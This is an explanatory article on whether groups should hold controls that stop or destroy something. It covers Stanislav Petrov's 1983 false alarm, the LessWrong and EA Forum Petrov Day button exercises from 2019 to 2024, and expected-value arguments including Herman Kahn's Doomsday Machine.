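# Big Red Button Dilemmas: Whether to Give a Group the Power to Shut Down or Destroy, and How to Prevent Misuse

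## What a big red button dilemma is

A big red button dilemma arises when a group must decide whether several people should hold a control that stops or destroys something of value. The group may need the control one day, but until then, each person with access adds to the risk that it will be used by mistake. Nuclear forces have faced this problem for decades. Less dangerous versions arise wherever there is an emergency stop, including on factory floors, in trains, on stock exchanges and, more recently, in companies that build AI systems. The group has to decide whether the button should exist, who can press it, how many of them must agree, and how to check a press before it takes effect.

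Two groups of friends, one in Seattle and one in Oxford, tried out the problem with cakes in September 2018. Each group had a cake and a launch button, linked through a website, that would make the other group lose its cake. A group that saw a launch coming had time to fire back, but some of the launches it saw were false alarms. Both groups saw several false alarms without firing, according to Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Seattle-Oxford Petrov Day 2018* (2018). Then, one second after the Seattle countdown reached zero, a man in Seattle assumed the game was over and pressed the button as a joke. He said afterwards that he had thought the button no longer worked. The Oxford countdown was still running, so Oxford lost and burned its cake.

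The story is silly but useful. The players had prepared for fear and revenge, but they lost a cake because of a joke and two clocks that showed different times.

A few terms make such cases easier to compare. A holder is a person or body able to press the button or contribute to a press. A stop option halts something that people can restart later, such as a train or a production line. A destruction option permanently destroys something of value, such as a city or a cake. In practice, a stop option can also destroy things, since a halted factory can restart but the batch in the vat may be ruined. A false press is a press when the holder should have left the button alone, whatever the cause, so the Seattle joke counts, as would a malicious press. A missed press is a failure to press when someone should have.

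A big red button dilemma is about who, if anyone, should hold a dangerous control. It differs from the red-or-blue button poll that spread online in April 2026, which is about how people coordinate a vote. In that poll, everyone privately presses red or blue. If more than half press blue, everyone lives; otherwise, only those who pressed red live.

### Why fewer false presses usually mean more missed ones

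Suppose a chemical plant gives its night supervisor a shutdown button and a gas detector with three alarm levels. The detector goes off 100 times. Real leaks cause 10 of those alarms (1 low, 3 medium and 6 high), and steam or dust causes the other 90 (60 low, 24 medium and 6 high). These numbers are invented. The supervisor can see the level of an alarm but not its cause, so she can only choose which level is high enough to press the button.

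| She presses at | False presses | Missed presses |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 90 | 0 |
| Medium or high | 30 | 1 |
| High only | 6 | 4 |
| Never | 0 | 10 |

No rule puts a zero in both columns, because six puffs of steam look exactly like six of the leaks. A better detector could reduce both errors at once. Telling the supervisor to be more careful or bolder only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

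The best row depends on how much harm each error does. If a false press does one unit of harm in lost production and a missed press does twenty, the four rules lead to 90, 50, 86 and 200 units of harm, so she should press at medium. If a destruction button replaces the shutdown button, and a false press does five times as much harm as a missed one, the totals are 450, 151, 34 and 10, counting a missed press as one unit. The least harmful rule is then never to press, which means the plant would be better off without the button.

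If more people can each press the button alone, the group will miss fewer real emergencies but suffer more false presses. Philosophers call this danger of false presses the unilateralist's curse, because the person whose judgement is most mistaken decides for the group. Requiring two people to agree makes false presses less likely but missed emergencies more likely.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

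Much of the writing about these dilemmas goes back to the early hours of 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov of the Soviet Air Defence Forces commanded an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. About three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Tom Nichols, a retired professor at the US Naval War College interviewed in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), calls the whole year "an ongoing war scare".

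The bunker received data from satellites that watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellites might extend that to 30 minutes. The Soviet Union had brought them into its command system only that year. Petrov's centre had to check satellite warnings and forward the valid ones to the main early-warning command centre.

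A siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he could not move at first. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left his leaders less time.

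He had several reasons to doubt the alert, and the best remembered is the small number of missiles. His training had led him to expect an American attack of hundreds, and in remarks that appear in *The 2024 Petrov Day Scenario* (2024) he pointed out that the United States had a thousand ready and that five "wouldn't wipe us out". He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radar showed nothing unusual. The lack of a radar signal was weak evidence in the first minutes, though, because Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. Finally, the alert had supposedly passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, which made him suspicious because he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances.

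So he called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. He had been firm on the phone, but thirty years later he put the odds that night at 50-50.

Forden and colleagues later worked out a probable cause. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up and in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, producing a new "launch" each time another cloud caught the light. If so, the second to fifth warnings repeated the first mistake and added almost no evidence of an attack, though they would have looked like mounting confirmation to an officer watching the screen.

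### How close it came

Petrov had no launch button, so he was a holder, as defined above, only in the weak sense that his report could contribute to someone else pressing one. Popular accounts tend to omit this. A classroom exercise by the Carnegie Council (2026) asks students to imagine being an officer whose report triggers an automatic retaliatory strike, then tells them that Petrov "faced this exact scenario". A feature by i24NEWS, *The Soviet officer who disobeyed orders and prevented nuclear war* (2026), states that the warning never reached senior command, which seems inconsistent with its later remark that his superiors began preparing a response. Forden and colleagues thought the alarm might have gone to the General Staff automatically, since by Petrov's account people there were already calling him for more information.

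The main dispute is over what those superiors would have done. The BBC article treats retaliation as almost certain in the climate of 1983. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, also believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated. The encyclopedia entry *Stanislav Petrov* contrasts his view with that of Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces and one of Forden's co-authors, who told Korducki that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information."

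He argues that the alarm had to pass through at least three more command centres, any of which could have recognised it as false, and that their staff had seen false alarms before. If all of them had failed, the leadership could have issued a preliminary command, which would have enabled the system to pass on a launch order but would not have fired anything. The launch order would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, because Soviet planners built their forces to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. He says the idea that Moscow would fire on a warning alone comes from American practice.

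This is the more detailed case, and it makes the claim that Petrov saved the world difficult to defend. Still, in 2000 Podvig and his co-authors themselves called that night's launch arrangements unclear, and people may not follow procedures during a reported attack. Chatham House, the London policy institute, takes the middle position that Petrov's report calmed a situation that could have led to the preliminary command. On that reading, he kept one barrier in place and others remained behind it. That is less than saving the world, but it still mattered because losing a barrier is dangerous during a war scare.

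A senior commander praised Petrov and promised him an award. An investigation followed, and Petrov believed the investigators were looking for a scapegoat for hardware that the state had rushed into service. He received a reprimand for gaps in his logbook, which he told them he couldn't fill in because he had a phone in one hand and the intercom in the other. He never received the award. According to i24NEWS, he thought that honouring him might have seemed to encourage officers to disregard orders, and would have embarrassed the people responsible for the warning system. The story stayed secret until the 1990s, and Petrov died in 2017.

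### From a blog post to a button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, turned the date into a commemoration. *9/26 is Petrov Day* (Yudkowsky, 2007) told the story in a few paragraphs and asked readers to "take a minute to not destroy the world". The post first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias and is now on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew up around his writing. It said Petrov acted solely on the five-missile argument, but a commenter soon added that the radar had detected nothing and the satellites were untried. Other commenters worried about incentives. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to send Petrov money. Carl Shulman called the incentives that Petrov's later life created "horribly perverse" and suggested a prize for people who avert disasters. He had a point, because an institution that reprimands an officer for stopping a false alarm teaches the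 next one to pass it on.

For some years, Petrov Day had no button that a participant could press to spoil the event. *Petrov Day is September 26* (Babcock, 2014) describes a ritual that a shared house in the Boston area held the year before. Five to ten people took turns reading aloud and lighting candles to make the risk of catastrophe feel real to people who already accepted it in the abstract.

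In *Petrov Day*, Arnold (2016) reported that several gatherings had used "The Button" that year. Andrew Rettek had proposed a big red button some time before, and another member of the community had recently thought of a good consequence for pressing it. In the solo version, pressing the button ended the presser's own party. In the paired version, pressing it started a two-minute countdown to the abrupt end of a party in another city, where people could retaliate before time ran out. Boston and New York paired up in this way. Arnold liked the effect but expected the button to spread faster than the ideas behind it, so that people might one day celebrate Petrov Day without thinking about catastrophe, much as people enjoy Santa Claus without early Christianity.

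Later organisers differed on whether to raise the stakes. In the strict version, everyone goes home in silence if someone presses the button. Boston's organisers rejected that rule in some years because guests had gone to a lot of trouble to come. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) records that by 2020 in-person buttons were common at celebrations in Oxford, Boston, Berkeley and New York. Since 2019, LessWrong had also been giving selected users the means to take down its front page.

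The solo button is an odd model of the real problem because there seems to be no reason to use it. When someone asked why anybody would ever press it, one organiser replied that he could think of no good reason, and that the point was to practise sitting together and not pressing. The only possible error is then a false press, so by the chemical plant calculation the group should throw the button away. Decisions about nuclear forces and emergency stops are hard because their owners believe that failing to press could sometimes lead to disaster.

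### Two reasons to admire the same man

People praise Petrov both for not setting off destruction and for trusting his own judgement over his instructions, but these two reasons imply different behaviour for anyone who holds a button. A commenter on *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) complained that the forum's exercise reversed the story, because Petrov became famous for refusing to do what his superiors expected, while the exercise shamed anyone who didn't conform. Another critic found it troubling to honour an officer for defecting against his own side just because the outcome happened to be good.

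Whether he even breached procedure is debatable. According to the BBC, the protocol required a decision based on the computer readouts, so calling the alarm false broke the rules. But Forden and colleagues describe his centre's task as validating warnings, which must include being able to reject them. On that view, he did his job well. He was reprimanded only for the state of his logbook.

Petrov's own words complicate this further. Besides his reasoning about the five missiles, *The 2024 Petrov Day Scenario* quotes a thought he had every time he was on duty. He imagined taking responsibility for a third world war and answered, "no, I wouldn't". If he based his decision on the evidence, he would presumably have reported a barrage of several hundred missiles as real. If he had already decided to refuse, he might have called any attack a malfunction, and the warning system might then have failed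 in a real attack. We can't tell from a single false alarm which was true, because he would have made the same call either way.

Thinking independently does not always lead to restraint, either. The man in Seattle also relied on his own judgment that the game had finished.

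## What happened when online communities gave themselves a button

Each year from 2019 to 2024, the LessWrong team came up with a different Petrov Day exercise. In every year except 2023, some users could take down the site's front page. The rest of the site stayed up, so people with a direct link to a post could still read it, and some regulars didn't notice when the front page went down. Still, a few thousand people visited the front page on a normal day and the team cared about it, so losing it would be a real if modest loss.

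### 2019: 102 clicks and no launch

For the first exercise, team member Ben Pace emailed personal launch codes to about 125 users he thought he could trust. Entering a valid code would remove the front page for 24 hours, and Pace promised to identify anyone who did it. He estimated a 40% chance of losing the page.

It survived. *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reports that 102 logged-in users clicked the red button and 18 submitted a code, but none of the 18 had received a real one. Eleven of those 18 accounts had no karma, the points users earn from others' votes on their writing. Some people had apparently opened accounts for the occasion, including "bomb_presser", who guessed eight zeros. Paul Crowley, who had a real code, posted a fake one on Facebook, and two people tried to use it, though one left off the last character.

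The 102 clicks look worse than they were, because the button had no label and sat where a visitor could easily hit it by accident, and several users typed in a code before finding out what the button did. The 125 code holders probably showed less restraint than it seems, since at least one of them found his code in his spam folder after the deadline, and nobody knows how many of the others ever saw theirs.

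The closest a real code holder came to a launch was when Jeff Kaufman offered to trade his code for a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation that the donor would not otherwise have made. The figure under discussion was $1,672. One interested user planned to get the code and immediately make the same offer to somebody else, to see how long the chain could grow. Another user thought $10 was clearly too low a price and $1 million clearly enough, but was unsure between about $500 and $20,000. A third doubted that anything under $10,000 would be worth it. Kaufman withdrew the offer after two other code holders objected, although the rules had not required him to consult them.

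### 2020: a forged message

The next year Pace more than doubled the number of holders, to about 275. He knew roughly 220 of them, of whom 140 had high karma and 80 had low karma. The other 50 were high-karma users he didn't know, and he spent about five hours reading what they had written. He favoured people who posted under their real names, since they had reputations to protect. The button now had a label saying that it would destroy LessWrong, and he lowered his estimate of the chance of a launch to 20%.

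The codes went out at 1:26 am Pacific time. One holder, Chris Leong, asked on Facebook and LessWrong whether he should press the button. Nobody on LessWrong answered in time, but someone who saw the Facebook post set up an account called petrov_day_admin_account and sent him a private message. Leong later posted the message under Pace's announcement. According to the message, he was in a smaller group of 30 users chosen for the second part of the experiment, and at least five of them had to enter their codes within 30 minutes, and at least 20 within six hours, to keep the site up.

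Leong entered his code about seven minutes later. The page went down at 4:33 am, a little over three hours after the codes went out.

Leong had several clues that something was wrong. Pace had sent the real instructions by both email and private message, while the forgery came only by private message and from an unfamiliar account. The text on the button hadn't changed. Leong considered asking on the announcement thread but thought a reply unlikely because so few people had commented there. The forger had also sent the message to two members of the LessWrong team, who could have exposed it at once if they had been awake. Another recipient, who opened the message more than six hours late, said he hadn't considered that it might be a trick either.

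Pace had looked for people who would not choose to take the page down. Leong said afterwards that he had been open to argument either way, but when he pressed the button, he believed he was keeping the page up. Pace concluded that good intentions were not enough and that code holders also had to be hard to fool. He also found a warning he had missed. In 2019, Leong was one of seven users with positive karma who clicked the button and guessed a code, and he was the only one of the seven to receive a real code in 2020. The warning was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because the 2019 button had no label and Leong didn't remember clicking it.

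The forged message made the exercise more like the false alarm of 1983. In 2019 people with launch codes had little reason to press the button except to make mischief or strike a bargain. In 2020 Leong received a false warning with a false deadline, and he seemed to have a duty to act. But he had 23 minutes to spare and could have written to the organisers first.

### 2021: two forums, each with a button for the other

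In 2021 LessWrong joined with the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. One hundred trusted users of each site received codes that could take down the other site's front page for the rest of the day. This imitated mutually assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other can retaliate.

Nobody launched, but perhaps half of the 200 holders did not know that they could. *Petrov Day Retrospective* reports that the organisers' mailing software recorded 70 of the EA Forum's 100 recipients opening the email on the day, but only 30 of LessWrong's 100. The true numbers may be higher, because such software usually misses readers who block images.

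Curiosity also led a user without codes to press the button. In a comment on *Honoring Petrov Day on the EA Forum 2021* (2021), the user described wanting to see what the next screen looked like, then finding no way to un-press the button. This did no damage because a launch still needed a code.

Ruby, the LessWrong organiser that year, counted the quiet day as a failure. He had hoped to find 200 people who wanted to belong to a group that doesn't take destructive actions. Instead he found that some objected to the exercise and others had thought it was a game.

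### 2022: anonymous access and a hole in the code

The 2022 exercise dropped the list of chosen users. Anyone with enough karma could launch, the code was public, and the team promised not to find out who had used it. The threshold started above 2,000 karma and fell every hour, so more people could launch as the day went on. Users could opt out in advance, and 35 did.

The exercise began at 8 pm Pacific time on 25 September. Nobody could launch for the first hour because the organiser had forgotten to publish the code. The page went down at 10:55 pm, when the threshold for launching was 2,100 karma, which 290 users should have met.

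None of them had done it. The program blocked anyone whose karma was below the threshold, but accounts with exactly zero karma had no karma figure on record, so the program had nothing to compare and let them through. A newcomer with no standing on the site therefore had the same power as its most respected users. A colleague had reviewed the faulty line before it went live, and may have suggested the logic.

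Oliver Habryka, who leads the team, found the fault because he had a nagging doubt about such an early launch. The anonymity was imperfect because the site still kept a record, left over from earlier years, of who had clicked the button, whether or not they had launched. About 50 people had clicked it, but none were above the threshold, which revealed the fault in the access rule. The team restored the page at 12:36 am and carried on.

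The next morning all of LessWrong went down briefly because an organiser had published a change without testing it properly. He had been trying to hide the opt-out box so that people who had given up their access couldn't change their minds. Then, at 5:33 pm, somebody launched successfully. By that time the threshold had fallen to 200 karma, and 1,504 users were eligible.

The organisers found the timing somewhat reassuring. The page had lasted about 90% of the day, excluding the 101 minutes it was down after the first launch. For much of the day, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, had expected it to last about 30%. Because the page fell only after the karma threshold dropped below 300, the organisers suggested that users with more than 300 karma were not the kind of people who would press the button.

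That doesn't follow, because lowering the threshold let new people in without shutting anyone out. Of the 1,504 people who could launch at 5:33 pm, 1,178 had more than 300 karma. If the presser was effectively chosen at random from the 1,504, the odds were more than three to one that it was one of these supposedly safer users. They also had a reason to wait, as the organisers admitted, since the presser would be harder to identify when more people were eligible.

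The threshold also fell as the hours passed, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of lower karma from that of a larger crowd or a later hour. European users with about 300 karma, for example, became eligible only in the middle of their night. Only 335 of the 1,178 were active on the site that day, and 271 of them visited the front page. The first outage probably changed behaviour too. One user said he and a friend had fully intended to press the button, but lost interest after the false start and went to bed. In 2020, the person who pressed it had more than 4,000 karma.

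Some people also worried about the market, because anyone who bet on a launch could cause one. The person with the largest such bet stood to gain play money worth about $260. One user who reviewed the trades afterwards estimated a 10% chance that the markets had significantly changed anyone's behaviour.

### 2023: a link instead of a button

The organisers wanted the next exercise to be less obviously an exercise, so they sent a private message to everyone who had recently been active, asking which of four virtues mattered most on Petrov Day. *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (2023) reports that 252 people answered. Of these, 57% chose avoiding actions that make the destruction of civilisation more likely, 22% chose resisting social pressure, 11% chose accurately reporting what you believe, and 10% chose adapting quickly to new situations.

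A second message then told 181 of the respondents that the most popular virtue would be the theme of the next year's event, but that they were in a minority and could overrule the result. The first minority voter to click a link would have their own choice adopted instead. Thirty-one people (17%) clicked.

The fastest person took 91 seconds. He later described panic about running out of time, a moment of satisfaction, and then a sinking feeling about what he thought he had overridden. He was actually in the majority, so he had overridden nothing. The organisers had told the majority group that it was a minority, mainly because sending everyone the same message was quicker.

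Another clicker, Max H, had thought about it for longer. He predicted that no virtue had won a majority, so the first click would only replace one minority's favourite with another's, and he thought most voters might be happier with that. His reasoning was sensible, but his prediction was wrong, since 57% had agreed on one virtue. Vanessa Kosoy, who also clicked, defended her quick decision in a comment that *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold, 2024) quotes at length. She said she was usually too slow in emergencies and did not want to train herself to prefer inaction. She did accept that she should have re-examined the decision afterwards, because she had misread the message.

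A 17% click rate is far higher than anything in the other years, but the harm was slight and a link in a message doesn't look like a weapon. Also, only the first click counted, so anyone who stopped to think was likely to lose to someone who hadn't.

The organisers at first announced that people who highly valued resisting social pressure were the most likely to click, then withdrew the claim because they had mismatched their data. In the corrected data, 8 of 40 people in that group clicked, compared with 17 of 104 in the majority group, a difference too small to mean anything.

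### 2024: generals, warning officers and a broken website

As a reward, the team invited the first clicker of 2023 to a meeting and gave him an hour to design the next exercise. Arnold and his colleagues then built a version of it in about 48 hours.

More than 300 users signed up, and 12 of them got roles. Two sides, East Wrong and West Wrong, had five generals each, and any general could launch alone. Each side also had a warning officer, who saw an unreliable count of incoming missiles every hour and had ten minutes to report either an attack or "all clear". The officers could not speak to anyone but could read a public channel where the two groups of generals talked. A successful strike would take the front page away from people on the losing side who had signed up. Arnold wanted the generals to have an interesting choice, so the karma rewards gave them some reason to fire.

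The generals used the channel to counter that incentive. Early in the afternoon they agreed that each side would tell the other if anyone launched, so that nobody could strike in secret. No general fired, and every report the organisers counted was an "all clear".

An hour into the game, the site crashed because a notification feature couldn't handle 300 people watching the generals' channel. The crash cut the officers off during a reporting window, so one of them messaged a moderator to say he wanted to report an attack if the missile count was above a certain number. His rule had about a 40% chance of producing a false alarm, given the numbers the program could pick. The organisers, unaware of the message, decided to skip that window, so his report wasn't counted.

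So an accident may have prevented a false warning, and nobody knows how the generals would have responded to one. The officer acted before the generals made their agreement, when he wasn't sure whether one of them could launch without the others knowing. The other officer, who presumably saw the same information, sent no such instruction.

### After 2024, and some smaller trials

In 2025 the LessWrong team dropped the button because the previous year's game would have been hard to improve on, and instead published an animated version of the candlelight ceremony. There seems to have been no website button in 2026 either, although the lack of an announcement is weak evidence. *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026) offered an updated script for small gatherings, which the AI model Claude Opus 5 estimated would take 60 to 80 minutes.

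Others ran their own trials. Jeffrey Ladish, who posts on the forum as landfish, held a small one with real donations at stake, in which one charity was "nuked". A comment under *Petrov Day Retrospective* says the two possible recipients were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, and the Against Malaria Foundation. The commenter liked this design because most forum users could accept either charity gaining at the other's expense, whereas burning money would have upset people much more. At an AI safety bootcamp in 2025, a teacher split the class into two teams that could destroy each other and fed them false alarms. One team fired, and the other did not retaliate.

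Both small trials ended in a launch, but they are weak evidence that an opposing side makes people more aggressive. LessWrong's exercises of 2021 and 2024 also had opposing sides, and nobody launched. People are also more likely to mention a game that ended in a launch.

| Year | Who could act | What a press would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 125 chosen users | Remove the front page for 24 hours | No valid code entered |
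| 2020 | About 275 chosen users | The same | Page down after about 3 hours, through a forged message |
| 2021 | 100 chosen users on each of two sites | Remove the other site's front page for the rest of the day | No launch |
| 2022 | Anyone above a falling karma threshold, anonymously | Remove the front page for the rest of the day | A coding fault allowed one launch after about 3 hours; another followed with about 2½ hours left |
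| 2023 | 181 poll respondents | Overrule the vote on the next year's theme | 31 clicked |
| 2024 | Ten generals, with two warning officers | Remove the front page for people on the other side | No launch |

### How much weight the record can bear

In the three years when the organisers chose who held codes, they sent out about 600, and one was used to bring down a page. The risk per holder was not simply 1 in 600, because many holders never opened the message, some took part more than once, and after Leong pressed the button in 2020 nobody else had a chance to make a mistake that day.

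The setup also changed every year. Between 2019 and 2020, the number of holders doubled, the button gained a label and a forger appeared. A second forum and the threat of retaliation were added in 2021, then anonymity and open access in 2022. If the page had survived in 2020, people might have credited the new label. Pace noticed a similar temptation in himself and others. He thought that if the page had gone down in 2019, people would have said it was obvious that you can't give codes to more than a hundred people. When it survived, many told him that it was obviously safe for the next year.

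However, a single case can show that something is possible, even if we don't know how often it happens. One forged message showed that a carefully chosen, well-meaning holder can be turned into a threat, and the fault of 2022 showed that an access rule can mistakenly give access to the people it should exclude.

It is harder to judge whether the years when nobody pressed the button tell us anything about how people would treat more dangerous ones. One commenter on *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* feared that the exercise would create a false sense of security, since people who leave one kind of button alone may not leave another alone. He also doubted that good habits on one forum could do much about a global problem. Another user answered that members of this community already ignored warnings and acted alone in ways that others thought harmful. He added that some of them would soon have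 real influence over AI and might as well practise. This is a fair argument for practising, but it doesn't address the first worry, because nobody has tested whether the practice carries over.

### Was there anything to decide?

The oldest objection to the exercises is that they offered no real choice. The unilateralist's curse concerns actions that might do some good. Pressing the LessWrong button did only harm, so people who pressed it for fun were trolls and the rest learned nothing about judgement. One critic proposed that a press should take the site down but also trigger a $10,000 donation to a charity of the presser's choice, with the presser's name kept secret.

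Habryka replied that the temptation was greater than the critic thought. Some people would find a launch funny enough to justify it, and others might sell their code for a good cause, as Kaufman had considered doing. With enough code holders, someone would decide that the reasons for pressing the button outweighed the reasons against. He was open to adding about $500 for charity. Another user disliked that idea because it would make the day about whether people cared more about a symbol than about saving lives.

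Kaufman's offer supports Habryka's view because it made the button a way to do good, and thoughtful people then disagreed about the price by a factor of a hundred or more. But Kaufman and his critics created the dilemma, and most holders probably never faced it.

People disagreed about how much was at stake. Ruby estimated that LessWrong cost the equivalent of about $2,700 a day to run at market wages, and reasoned that it must be worth at least that much. A commenter started from a much higher value of $10 million a year, or nearly $30,000 a day. He then took off 90% because losing one day does less harm than the average suggests, and another 90% because only the front page would go down, which left about $300.

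The same commenter pointed out that a higher figure would be worse for the organisers. By then the page had gone down in one of three years. If $30,000 had been at risk, the expected loss was $10,000 each time, and the ritual would have to produce more than that in trust or learning. Ruby accepted $10,000 as a reasonable threshold, since the event took one or two weeks of staff time. An exercise may therefore not justify risking a stake large enough to make people take the button seriously.

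### Consent and blame

In the first three years, nobody asked the holders whether they wanted a code. Those who objected had no good way to show it, because leaving the code unused looked the same as taking part, and using it did damage and invited punishment. Ruby called this complaint fair. The EA Forum's organiser agreed that "opting out is still opting in" and apologised to anyone the exercise had upset. Some users disagreed, arguing that people who run a voluntary forum should be free to make bold decisions without a vote.

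In response, the later exercises let users opt out in 2022, and in 2024 only people who had signed up could lose anything. These changes answer the ethical complaint but make the results harder to interpret. People who volunteer for a dangerous control may differ from those who would get one through their work, and some of those who opted out in 2022 did so to make sure they would never press the button.

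There was also an argument about who would be to blame for a launch, since the organisers had built the button. In 2022, one user calculated the shares with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit or blame among people who produce a result together. Each participant's share is the chance that, if they all arrived in a random order, that participant would complete a combination that can cause the harm. A launch needs the organisers, counted as one participant, and at least one user willing to press the button. If six users are willing, the organisers complete the combination unless they arrive first, so they carry six-sevenths of the blame, about 86%. One of the organisers had guessed at an even split, which matches the Shapley value if only one user would press.

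The calculation counts a careless press of the button the same as a considered one, so it can't show who behaved worse. But it weakens the claim that Leong caused most of the harm in 2020.

### Whether fear of punishment did the work

Until 2022, a launch would have damaged the reputation of whoever pressed the button. Ruby conceded that entering a code, or just talking about it, could affect someone's job prospects. An EA Forum user who had treated the 2021 exercise as a game was privately warned about such consequences. In *Clarifying the Petrov Day Exercise*, she thanked the people who had warned her but said the exercise was no longer fun. If it was a social experiment, she wanted people to be able to consent and experts in war games to help design it. Even then, she doubted that it resembled nuclear war closely enough to yield useful data.

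Ruby apologised for the invitation, which a newcomer could have thought was for a murder mystery party. He still defended the seriousness of the day, arguing that a community that may face real decisions like this should practise treating them with respect.

Critics replied that this meant the result was not evidence of trust. The organisers picked people who seemed unlikely to press and then threatened their reputations. A forum with thousands of members will contain 100 people who behave well under those conditions, so finding them shows more about the organisers' skill at choosing than about the community. Ruby answered that finding such a core group was part of the aim. But the people most sensitive to the forum's disapproval would be the easiest to select, and they might press if the forum expected them to.

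Only the anonymous exercise of 2022 bears directly on whether fear of exposure restrained people. The page lasted most of the day without that threat, so fear was probably not the only restraint. But the anonymity depended on a promise. Habryka said that making a launch truly untraceable would have taken many hours of work and changes to the site's records that he thought unwise. A cautious user could reasonably have acted as if someone might one day check who had launched.

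### The argument over what Petrov did

People complained that the exercise rewarded obedience, when Petrov is admired for resisting it, and this led to several attempts to fix the exercise. One user suggested paying $500 to the first person to launch and giving $2,000 to a good cause if nobody did. Participants would then have a selfish reason to press the button and an altruistic reason not to, which is closer to the position of an officer who could have protected himself by passing the alarm on. Another user doubted that Petrov was in this position, because a Soviet launch could have led to American missiles killing him too.

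Ruby thought the critics tied Petrov Day too closely to one man. He argued that leaders who stepped back from escalation in the Cuban missile crisis also deserve credit, and that the main point is that people had destructive options and didn't use them. His opponent replied that this standard was too easy to meet, since every leader of a nuclear power since 1945 has refrained from starting a nuclear war. In the opponent's view, Petrov stood out because he made the right decision while uncertain and under pressure. Ruby tried to keep both ideas in his own rule, which was that people should use their own judgement to avoid destruction but shouldn't rely on it alone to cause any.

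Some objected to the button's existence. One user wrote that, on a day about not blowing ourselves up, LessWrong had made weapons nobody needed and handed them out, like a recovering addict who carries drugs around to prove that he can resist them. Another user had argued in 2020 that the risk was worth taking because it could provide something more valuable, evidence that people could hold destructive power without abusing it. The evidence on whether they can is mixed so far.

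Another criticism was that the button confused two jobs. A warning officer should sometimes defy a faulty system, while a state with nuclear weapons should not act alone. The 2024 game separated these jobs, and Arnold wanted the officers' rewards to depend on reporting what they believed. But a player who studied the rules noticed that at most one of the day's reports could coincide with a real attack, and that the missile counts were too unreliable to outweigh those odds, so the best way to earn karma was to report "all clear" every time. One of the two officers said he did this regardless of the missile count on his screen, once the generals had promised to be honest.

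## Whether a group should hold a power to destroy

The forum organisers built a button and then looked for people who would leave it alone. Groups with more to lose can start one step earlier and ask whether the button should exist. Creating it makes sense if, over a typical year,

*chance of a real need × harm averted × chance the press works > chance of a false press × harm of a false press + side costs.*

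The harm averted is the harm that a proper press prevents minus whatever it destroys. For example, an army that burns its own food stores to starve an invader has to subtract the lost food. Other drawbacks of having a button include the need to guard and maintain it, and the risk that thieves will try to steal it, blackmailers will threaten its holders, or rivals will build their own.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real need to press the button arises in 1% of years. Pressing it then would work 90% of the time and, when it worked, would avert 100 units of harm. In 5% of years, somebody presses the button when there is no need.

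| | Recoverable stop | Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per year | 0.01 × 100 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.01 × 100 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Harm of one false press | 10 | 100 |
| Expected cost of false presses per year | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Balance before side costs | +0.4 | −4.1 |

The stop option passes as long as its side harms stay below 0.4. The destruction option fails by a wide margin. It would pass only if the group cut the chance of a false press to below 0.9% a year, or faced a real need more often than once every 18 years. Even then, the group should check whether a stop would provide most of the same benefit.

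People's estimates can also be very wrong. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and were fairly sure it would fall between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. If weapons physicists can be that wrong, a group estimating how often its members will press the button by mistake should allow a wide margin of error.

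### Deterrence and the Doomsday Machine

This sum leaves out deterrence, which is the main argument for holding a power to destroy. A deterrent succeeds when nobody attacks and nobody presses the button, so its benefit is how much it lowers the chance of an attack, multiplied by the harm an attack would do.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described an extreme version of this idea in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960). He imagined a Doomsday Machine that could destroy the earth and would cost about $10 billion. It would sit thousands of feet underground, linked to a computer and to thousands of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off. A Soviet leader would know that ordering an attack meant his own death along with everyone else's.

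Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. He thought a doomsday machine would probably beat every existing or proposed weapon on all but the last of these. He expected it to have fewer accidents than a force spread across submarines, silos and bombers, because it had a simple design and few buttons, but he still considered the risk unacceptable.

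The machine was not controllable enough, because nobody could intervene once it had triggered and a failure would kill too many people. Giving national leaders a button in place of the computer would not make the idea acceptable. Kahn doubted that NATO or the United States would spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over the whole world.

He thought Western countries would reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million deaths if ordinary deterrence failed. The world then held three billion people, so a failure that set off the machine and killed everyone would be 15 times as deadly as one that killed 200 million. To reduce expected deaths, the machine would have to make disaster more than 15 times less likely, counting accidents as well as attacks. If the chance of nuclear war without the machine were 1% a year, the chance of it going off for any reason would have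 to stay below about 1 in 1,500 a year.

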